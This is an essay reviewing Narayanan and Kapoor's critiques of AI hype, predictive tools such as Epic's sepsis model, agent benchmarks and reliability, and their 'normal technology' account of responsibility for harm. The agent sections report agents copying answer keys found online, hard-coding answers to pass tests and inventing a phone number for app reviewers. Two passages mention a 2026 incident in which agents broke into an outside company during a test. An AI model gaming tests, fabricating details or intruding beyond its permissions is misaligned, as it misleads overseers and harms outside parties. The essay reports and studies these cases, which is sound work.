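# Narayanan and Kapoor on AI agents, hype and responsibility for harm

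## How hype about AI products hides the people responsible

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence. They worked together at Princeton University, Narayanan as a professor and Kapoor, a former software engineer at Facebook, as a doctoral student. They believe that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that those who build and use it should answer for the harm it does. Both call themselves optimists about the technology.

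According to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, Narayanan teamed up with Kapoor after slides from his 2019 lecture, "How to recognize AI snake oil", went viral. Kapoor was taking a course Narayanan co-taught on the limits of prediction. In 2022 they started a newsletter to scrutinise claims about AI, called AI Snake Oil until 2025 and AI as Normal Technology since. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) developed that work into *AI Snake Oil*, a book on which kinds of AI work and which do not. In "AI Agents That Matter" (2024), they and their colleagues criticised how researchers test AI agents. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argued that AI, however powerful, will spread through society much as electricity and the internet did. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and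 AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit that studies how institutions can adapt to advanced AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" to mean something people use and can keep under control, as opposed to a humanlike actor with a will of its own. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as running code or booking a flight, with limited supervision. The developer is the company or person that builds a model or product, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use on real tasks. If a software firm sells its program to a hospital, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

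"Responsible" can mean causing a harm, being to blame for it, or being legally liable for it. Suppose a hospital's warning software gives a dying patient a low risk score and no doctor comes. The score may be part of what caused the death. Blame falls on whoever ought to have acted otherwise, perhaps the vendor who overstated what the software could do or the manager who bought it without a trial. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong or leave several careless people paying nothing. Software can cause a harm, but if it is a tool, it cannot be to blame or pay, so any account of an accident that stops at the software leaves out the people who can be blamed or made to pay.

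### The eighteen pitfalls

Hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence, produces accounts that hide the people responsible. In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, published in September 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) listed ways that news stories hype AI. They read over 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the faults into four groups: false comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, reliance on sources with something to sell, and failure to mention limitations. Neither the checklist nor the newsletter post that introduced it, AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, explains how they picked the articles or how often each fault turned up. Readers can therefore use the checklist to recognise the faults, but not to judge how common they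 are.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a December 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product for grading schoolwork. They counted 19 problems in about 1,500 words. The story opens with a New Jersey algebra teacher who credits Bakpax with better homework grades. The reporter writes that "the system's auto-grader teaches itself how to score", but according to Kapoor and Narayanan, Bakpax compared each student's answer with a correct answer that somebody had already entered. The story leaves out the work of the teachers who developed the assignments and digitized them. It also credits online courses with having "freed teachers from lecturing", though someone had to record those lectures and keep the sites running. Phrases such as "auto-grade" match the company's promotional copy, which Kapoor and Narayanan found on an archived version of its website. The reporter also cites a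 study as showing that machine-learning systems can outdo human tutors, but the study never mentions machine learning.

The AI as Normal Technology post notes that Bakpax shut down in May 2022 and calls this hardly a surprise in a field where so many products fail. The hint that Bakpax failed is misleading. THE Journal's *Teachers Pay Teachers Buys Bakpax Automated Grading Platform* (2022) reported that March that a larger education company was buying Bakpax and would add automated grading to its own service. The website closed after a sale, so its closure is poor evidence that the product failed.

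Three of the eighteen pitfalls bear directly on responsibility. Pitfall 1 is attributing agency to AI. The example, from the Bakpax story, is "Artificial intelligence is starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading". Somebody at a school chose the product, a teacher decided which homework to run through it, and a company decided what would count as a matching answer. With "artificial intelligence" as its subject, the sentence leaves out all three, so a parent whose child's test was marked wrongly can't tell from it whom to complain to.

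Pitfall 16, downplaying human labour, also makes AI tools seem to run by themselves, because readers never hear about the work behind them. Kapoor and Narayanan point to *Ghost Work*, a book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri about this hidden labour, and are partly concerned that workers get no credit. But leaving out the workers also makes it harder to see who is at fault. If someone mislabels the data used to build a tool, readers can recognise the error as a person's mistake only if they know that people label the data.

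The excuse that a system is a "black box" is pitfall 18, which Kapoor and Narayanan call the fallacy of inscrutability. A WIRED article had argued that models with huge numbers of parameters are beyond human understanding, and so can't be used in ways that comply with laws on discrimination and explanation, for instance in credit scoring. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that this ignores research on interpreting models and, more importantly, misreads the legal requirements, which concern how an algorithm treats people. A lender can find out whom its software turns down, and how often, without understanding the model's parameters. Calling the system inscrutable shifts attention from the developer's choices to the mathematics, which lets the developer avoid answering for those choices.

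This argument is convincing for software that makes one kind of decision repeatedly, because someone can tabulate the results. It is less convincing for a general-purpose language model, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and a reader raised this doubt in a comment on the original post. But even then, not knowing how a model works internally does not excuse the decision to release it.

### Why institutions buy predictions that fail

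*AI Snake Oil* extends the argument from newspapers to customers. It criticizes predictive AI, software that forecasts an outcome for a person, such as illness or reoffending, so that someone can act on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor define snake oil as AI that does not and cannot work as advertised, and they say that most of it is predictive AI in the extract that Spike (2024) introduced in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*. The word "AI" helps to sell it. ChatGPT and a bank's loan-scoring software have almost nothing in common, but because both are called AI, the weaker product benefits from the reputation of the stronger.

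Why do the forecasts fail? Partly because the facts that matter are not in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three defendants of the same age, with the same number of past offences and the same family history. One is full of remorse, the police arrested another by mistake, and the last is itching to finish the job. The software must give all three the same score. The authors report that such tools do only slightly better than random guessing, and Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, quotes Narayanan putting their accuracy below 70 percent at best. (A coin is an odd yardstick, though. A court deciding whether to use the tool needs to know how well judges do without it.)

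People also change their behaviour once a score matters to them. Planners considered ranking kidney patients by how long each would live after a transplant, which would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young and so weakened people's incentive to look after their kidneys. Patients and doctors took part in the design, someone noticed the problem, and the planners dropped the idea. The problem is cruder in hiring, where some companies sell software that rates an applicant's personality from a 30-second video. In experiments that Narayanan cited, adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses produced "radically different scores".

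A predictive model can do harm even when it is accurate and works as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI Snake Oil* under the heading "A Good Prediction Is Not a Good Decision", and the insurer Allstate is an example. In 2013 Allstate proposed to set rates in Maryland with a model that produced what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "suckers list" of customers who would face steep increases. People over 62 were heavily overrepresented, possibly because they are less likely to shop around. Maryland rejected the proposal as discriminatory, but according to the book, Allstate uses the tool in at least ten other states.

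Narayanan explained why organizations buy AI products that malfunction when he told Justin Hendrix (2024), in the interview *AI Snake Oil*, that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". A personnel department with a thousand applications for one post needs a shortlist. Software that amounts to an elaborate random number generator will still produce ten names and give the department an excuse for choosing them. In the book's Medicare example, software estimated that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On that day her insurance payments stopped, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that insurers may have adopted such software to keep nursing homes from housing patients indefinitely, and only later used it to cut costs. This fits their general claim that "efficiency is exactly what results in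 a lack of accountability", because the savings come from removing the people to whom a patient might have appealed.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's book, the blame falls on companies, researchers and journalists for supplying the hype, and on struggling institutions for creating the demand. In an interview for getAbstract's *Companies Deploying AI Have a Powerful Role* (2025), they said that companies deploying AI also help shape what developers build. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a critical essay on the book, is harsher about the customers, and describes governments and militaries that buy AI without much concern for the people subject to it. Better evidence should help buyers whom hype has deceived, but it will change very little at a personnel department that is content with random numbers as long as they come with an excuse, and outside pressure will be needed there.

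### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case in their book, according to *AI & Transparency*, a University of Texas case study from Ethics Unwrapped.

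Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who will not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside test that Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an area under the curve of 0.63 when they ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

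Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospital stays. The software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 843 of the alerts, about 12 percent, were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The software flagged a septic patient whom doctors had not treated promptly in only 183 cases, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases. Both Ethics Unwrapped and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* wrongly give the figure as 7 percent of the cases in which treatment was late or missing, an example of pitfall 9 (misreporting what a study found).

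Singh attributed the gap between the two scores to how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected, which is an example of pitfall 16. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study that used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. On that data, the model did no better than a coin toss.

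Epic objected that the Michigan team had not calibrated the model to its own patients, had used a different definition of sepsis and had overlooked two earlier studies. It also told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*) that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22 percent at one health system and 7 percent at another after they adopted the model. Singh granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. The same article cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that its programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily Epic's, though the number of hospitals using the product was still not good evidence that it worked.

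Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe Epic's original model as a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model, which adds up weighted inputs. Epic could read the weights, but outsiders couldn't because Epic treated the model as a trade secret.

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that used an international consensus definition of sepsis and could be tuned on a hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. False alarms were still common, and with a 12-hour window, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case.

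That result is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that predictive AI "will likely never work". Narayanan and Kapoor base that claim on the difficulty of predicting human behaviour, whereas sepsis is a medical condition. The case supports a more modest rule, that a hospital should test a product on its own patients before relying on it. It also shows that once a developer has fixed its product, blame can shift to the organisations that keep using the old version. By Epic's own count, more than 100 health-care organisations were still running the original model as of August 2025. Whether that has harmed any patients is unknown, because a bad prediction does not necessarily lead to harm and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

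### Electricity and agents

Two of the eighteen pitfalls now apply to the people who wrote them. In Pitfall 6, Kapoor and Narayanan warned reporters against uncritical comparisons between AI and electricity or the industrial revolution, which they called "a great marketing tactic". Their example was a Financial Times article that repeated without challenge the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI may matter more than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. Three years later they made such comparisons themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully prepare for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. STABL's founders call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology".

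Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is not uncritical about the pace of change. Altman's comparison is about size, while theirs includes a mechanism. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a technology, and that organisations are slow to do so. This lowers expectations of speed, which does little to promote AI, and they state the limits of their foresight. Their claim about size is more open to that criticism. "Transformative" is a forecast of magnitude, and under pitfall 6, such forecasts need real-world evidence. Kapoor and colleagues present it as one of four theses that define their worldview.

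Pitfall 1 has held up less well. It covers describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, and also "implying that they may soon be able to do so". A reporter who wrote in 2022 that software would soon act unsupervised would have broken this rule but been right, as became clear in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Pitfall 7 is better qualified, since it covers claims about future progress only when they come without evidence. Pitfall 1 has no such condition. Its demand for accuracy still holds. If a system did act alone, a reporter should say so, and then find out who gave it access and who decided that nobody needed to watch it.

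By the time he spoke about the book at MIT, Narayanan no longer disputed that agents could act. He said they could navigate a website or do the shopping, but not as reliably as users expect, and that products built on them were "pretty much dead on arrival".

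## What their tests of AI agents found

Narayanan's doubts about agents came from testing them. In *New paper*, a July 2024 post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor announced a study of how researchers evaluate agents. They wrote that researchers had used "agent" without a formal definition, which let marketers hijack the word, but that it still meant something. They treated being an agent as a matter of degree and drew three clusters of properties from existing definitions.

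One cluster is environment and goals. A system is more agentic if it works in a complicated setting over a long time and pursues a goal without being told how to reach it. Another cluster is user interface and supervision, meaning how far a person can instruct the system in ordinary language and leave it to act. The last is system design, which covers the use of tools such as web search, the ability to plan, and whether a language model or a fixed program decides what happens next.

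A chatbot that drafts emails is not very agentic. It becomes more agentic when someone connects it to an email account, and even more so if the user lets it send messages without asking first. That last change is the user's decision and doesn't alter the model. Calling an agent autonomous is one of the pitfalls on the checklist. A reporter who does so may be right but still leave out the person who chose to stop supervising it.

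### Simple methods against complex agents

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues examined benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems. They began with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Several agents had scored highly on it with elaborate designs in which a model debugs its code, reviews its mistakes or searches through alternative solutions.

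Kapoor and colleagues compared three of these agents with much simpler methods. "Retry" runs the same model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" also retries, but gradually raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, reaching GPT-4 only after three cheaper models have failed. Every other method uses GPT-4 from the start. The table gives averages over five runs.

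| Method | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB (debugging agent) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (search agent) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (reflecting agent) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Neither LATS nor Reflexion did better than GPT-4 on its own. The researchers who introduced these agents had not presented cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared such an agent with plain retrying.

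HumanEval is fairly easy, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that debugging and reflection may help on harder problems. Retrying also works only when the agent can find out that it has failed. Programming problems often come with tests, but flight bookings don't, and an agent that tried to book a flight five times might buy five tickets.

Their remedy is to plot accuracy against cost. The Pareto curve on this plot joins the agents that offer the best accuracy for the money, and it includes mixtures of two agents. Sending 76 percent of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost $1.93 for the full set, the same as GPT-4 alone, but should solve about 91 percent of the problems instead of 89.6. GPT-4 alone therefore falls below the curve, even though no single method in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. The plot also shows how much extra accuracy costs. Moving from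 warming to LDB costs another $3.91 and raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which is well within the variation between runs.

Developers can use the same plot to design cheaper agents. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and scored agents on whether they retrieved the right articles. DSPy, a framework that tunes prompts automatically, was putting up to eight worked examples into every prompt, which users pay for on every run. Kapoor and colleagues changed the tuning to favour short prompts as well as accurate ones. This cut running costs by 53 percent with GPT-3.5 and 41 percent with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The tuning cost less than $4, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions.

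### Benchmarks that mislead buyers

A sound benchmark can still mislead a customer. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, in which researchers use benchmarks to learn which changes improve a model, from downstream evaluation, in which a company chooses a system for its product. The company needs to know what the system will cost and how well it will do the company's own work.

NovelQA is a good benchmark for evaluating models. It tests whether they can handle very long texts by giving them a whole novel and asking all the questions about it, up to 100, at once. But readers ask one question at a time, and having a model process the whole novel for each question is very expensive. The alternative is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant passages and passes only those to the model. Kapoor and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half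 as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions were asked one at a time. A company building a bot to answer questions about books could easily choose the wrong design if it relied on the benchmark.

Another problem is that agents can use shortcuts tailored to a benchmark. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and Wikipedia. The leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8 percent, more than double the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written rules for the benchmark's specific tasks. To find a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the web address, which would stop working if Reddit changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse the developers of cheating, because the developers had set out to handle a known list of tasks. The score is misleading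 only if someone reads it as STeP's chance of success on an unfamiliar website.

The usual protection is a held-out test, made of tasks that developers cannot see while they build. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the broader the claim for an agent, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the visible ones. An agent meant for the web in general should face websites it has never met. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they reviewed, only five had a suitable held-out set or plans for one. Seven had none and no sign of one coming. (The count is rough, since they often had to guess how general a benchmark's designers meant it to be.)

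### Two percent at every step

An agent that does well on single steps can still fail as a product because the chance of an error grows with each step. In the July 2024 post, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a flight-booking agent that calls a language model dozens of times, with a 2 percent chance of error at each call. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the booking, a task that takes 50 calls succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50), and one that takes 100 calls about 13 percent. To complete the 50-call task 90 percent of the time, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.2 percent per call.

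Real agents can notice and fix their mistakes. If this agent fixed nine errors in ten, its effective failure rate per step would drop from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and its success rate over 50 steps would rise from 36 percent to 90 percent. Errors also cluster, so if most of them fall on a few awkward bookings, the other bookings will succeed more often than multiplying the per-step success rates predicts.

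The philosopher Toby Ord tested a version of this reasoning against data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. He changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task.

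An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour would complete about 6 percent of four-hour tasks if its failure rate were constant, but about 20 percent if the rate declined as much as Hamilton typically found. With that decline, it would complete 84 percent of six-minute tasks, compared with 93 percent at a constant rate. The constant-rate model therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones, and a deployer who needs 99 percent success should expect to get it only on very short tasks. How short is uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different answers.

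### What the logs showed

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers kept the logs, which show how an agent reached its results, while a benchmark score gives only the results. They also varied the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around a model. On one web benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. Setting models to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

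Kapoor and colleagues then used language models to search the logs for misbehaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases on a benchmark of web-research tasks, an agent found the answers online, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On programming and science tasks, some agents wrote plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the tests. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card, though the bookings were simulated and nobody lost money. Looking up an answer key is also far less serious than the 2026 incident in which agents attacked an outside company during a test. But a benchmark that records only success or failure gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card number, even though a deployer would not treat those failures as equal.

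In the logs, agents that fixed an error partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. This is a correlation, and errors may be easier to fix on easier tasks, but it shows that agents can still succeed after making a mistake.

Some of the faults were in the tests. The official version of one benchmark came with a customer-service agent whose prompt contained examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, and threw the results out. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so low scores can understate an agent's ability too.

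### Accuracy and reliability

Two agents can both succeed 80 percent of the time and be very different to work with. One might fail on the same fifth of tasks every time, so its user learns not to give it those tasks, while the other fails at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues set out to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, released in February 2026. They later extended the paper to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

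Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, they divided reliability into four dimensions and devised twelve measures:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
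- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

They measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are by running each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, since the user knows what to expect in both cases. An agent that should always grant a refund but does so in only three of five runs scores 0.04 on that task.

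Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and hardly at all on GAIA, which sets open-ended research tasks. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when the same request was reworded. Their confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task.

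Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but their predictability measure partly depends on it. The measure is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. Rising accuracy should therefore have raised overall reliability, which makes the small gains in reliability more striking.

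The evidence is still narrow, because the study used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and τ-bench supplied only 26 tasks after the researchers dropped 24 with errors. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026. In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave reasons why they might be wrong, including that agents would reach full reliability in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They doubt this will happen, because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99. They also think that unsupervised work with high stakes needs between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy, and that agents are not on course to reach it. The study's data can't settle that forecast.

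### Agents in late 2026

In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the more ambitious agent products had failed. The Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI pin, devices meant to reduce people's dependence on their phones, were too slow and unreliable, and Devin, an "AI software engineer", was available only through a waiting list. That was a fair description of the market then, but as of late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

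Narayanan and Kapoor's later work records part of the change. In April 2026 Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, described an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent forgot where it had stored the right login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to step in to deal with one of these errors. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking its status. The paper also surveys other people's experiments. Agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000, and it could compile the Linux kernel. An agent running a small shop for the same company eventually made a weekly profit, but Wall Street Journal staff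 still talked it into giving everything away.

These are single cases, chosen to find out what agents can do at their best. A business can't use them to estimate how often an agent will succeed, but they do show that agents can perform well outside benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues now stress that benchmarks can understate ability as well as overstate it. The 2024 paper had already touched on this, citing an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on hard programming problems from zero to 86 percent.

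### Who vouches for an agent

*AI Agents That Matter* is about measurement. Kapoor and colleagues say benchmark designers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one good test is easier than inspecting every agent. They do not discuss who is responsible when an agent harms somebody, so any moral conclusion is an inference from their results.

A score measures how an agent performed under the conditions of a test, which suggests that a developer who publishes one can vouch for the agent under those conditions but not far beyond them. Developers also choose which figures to publish. The French company Mistral promoted a model by plotting performance against "active parameters", the part of the model in use at any moment, as a stand-in for cost. The chart made one of its models appear to cost about the same as a rival from Meta, although one provider charged twice as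 much for the Mistral model.

The deployer knows things the developer doesn't, such as how its customers phrase their requests, what a mistaken refund costs and whether an employee will check the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but it would be a bad choice to handle refunds alone. Before putting an agent in charge of refunds, the deployer should therefore test it on refunds, repeatedly and in many wordings, just as a hospital should try a sepsis model on its own patients. Relying on the developer's benchmark score instead would be a poor excuse if something went wrong.

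Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to saying this themselves in March 2026, when they and three colleagues advised the US government on agent security in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They recommended that deployers set minimum levels of reliability before releasing an agent and retest it regularly. They also cited a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. They wrote that the case "established" that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs, but one provincial tribunal's decision about a chatbot is weak support for such a general claim.

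However, a deployer's tests can become outdated without its knowledge. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without telling customers. A company that tested its agent carefully in March could be running it on a different model in April. If the new model made a mistake that the old one wouldn't have, much of the blame would belong to the provider for not disclosing the change.

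## Who answers for accidents: self-driving cars and "AI as Normal Technology"

When a provider swaps a model without notice and a deployer relies on old tests, each can say the other should have caught the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to such disputes, in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), is to give developers and deployers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. Their main evidence that this can work comes from self-driving cars.

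Narayanan and Kapoor mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. They predict that AI's largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also argue that people should treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it, which they think requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept one part without the others. For example, someone who expects AI to spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do could still agree that companies should be held responsible for it.

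### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison often behind fears of superintelligence, that AI will surpass people as people surpassed other animals. They argue that species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.

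On this view, people lose control of AI in two steps. Capable systems gain power, then act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the model itself behave as its developer or user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first step. Even a model that can answer any question about banking can't empty an account until someone gives it access or it finds a way in.

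Most of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older branches of engineering. "Least privilege" means giving a program only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set limit, and designers can make actions reversible. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can watch it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because either the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win the business. They expect supervising AI to take up a growing share of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

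### Five kinds of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor hold developers and deployers responsible for accidents. They think the market will often give these companies enough reason to be careful, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. One gap is that pedestrians, unlike customers, can't avoid a dangerous car by buying a different one.

In an arms race, competitors deploy AI with too little oversight because the careful ones lose business. Similar races happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety. Those races ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences, so Narayanan and Kapoor think each industry's regulators should handle the problem. They are less worried about races between countries, since accidents mostly harm the country that permitted them, but they leave military AI out of the analysis.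 Asked on the podcast Capitalisn't whether rivalry with China could overcome the factors that usually slow deployment, Narayanan called it "absolutely something to worry about".

Misuse needs a different defence because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and in biology on suppliers who screen orders for dangerous materials. They grant that alignment deters casual offenders. But their approach leaves much of the defence to organisations that didn't build the model and had no say in its release.

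Misalignment means that a system acts against its developer's or user's intent, although nobody meant harm. The famous example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be sent for repair long before anyone trusted it with more responsibility. They regard hidden bad behaviour in a model as an engineering problem that developers should test for, and they expect defences against misuse to help against misalignment too.

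The remaining risks are systemic, such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press. AI can contribute to all of these while working as its owner wishes, so better engineering won't prevent them. Governments have to act, for instance by strengthening safety nets and taxing AI companies to fund journalism. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

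### Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars and conclude that the safer ones did better in the market, partly because they were safer. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, published safety data voluntarily and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was about to close by the time of the essay. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accused of using customers as test subjects, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

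Four companies are very little evidence for a correlation, let alone a cause. The clearest case is Cruise, which by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. A regulator made that decision, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that regulation played a "small but helpful role". It suggests that the market worked as well as it did because regulators could take a company's cars off the road.

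Tesla's responsibility for accidents was still an open question in 2025, and a court has since set damages for one crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. While he bent down to look for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled with the victims. Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and went to trial.

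In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible because, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The company argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge, Beth Bloom, had refused to overturn the verdict.

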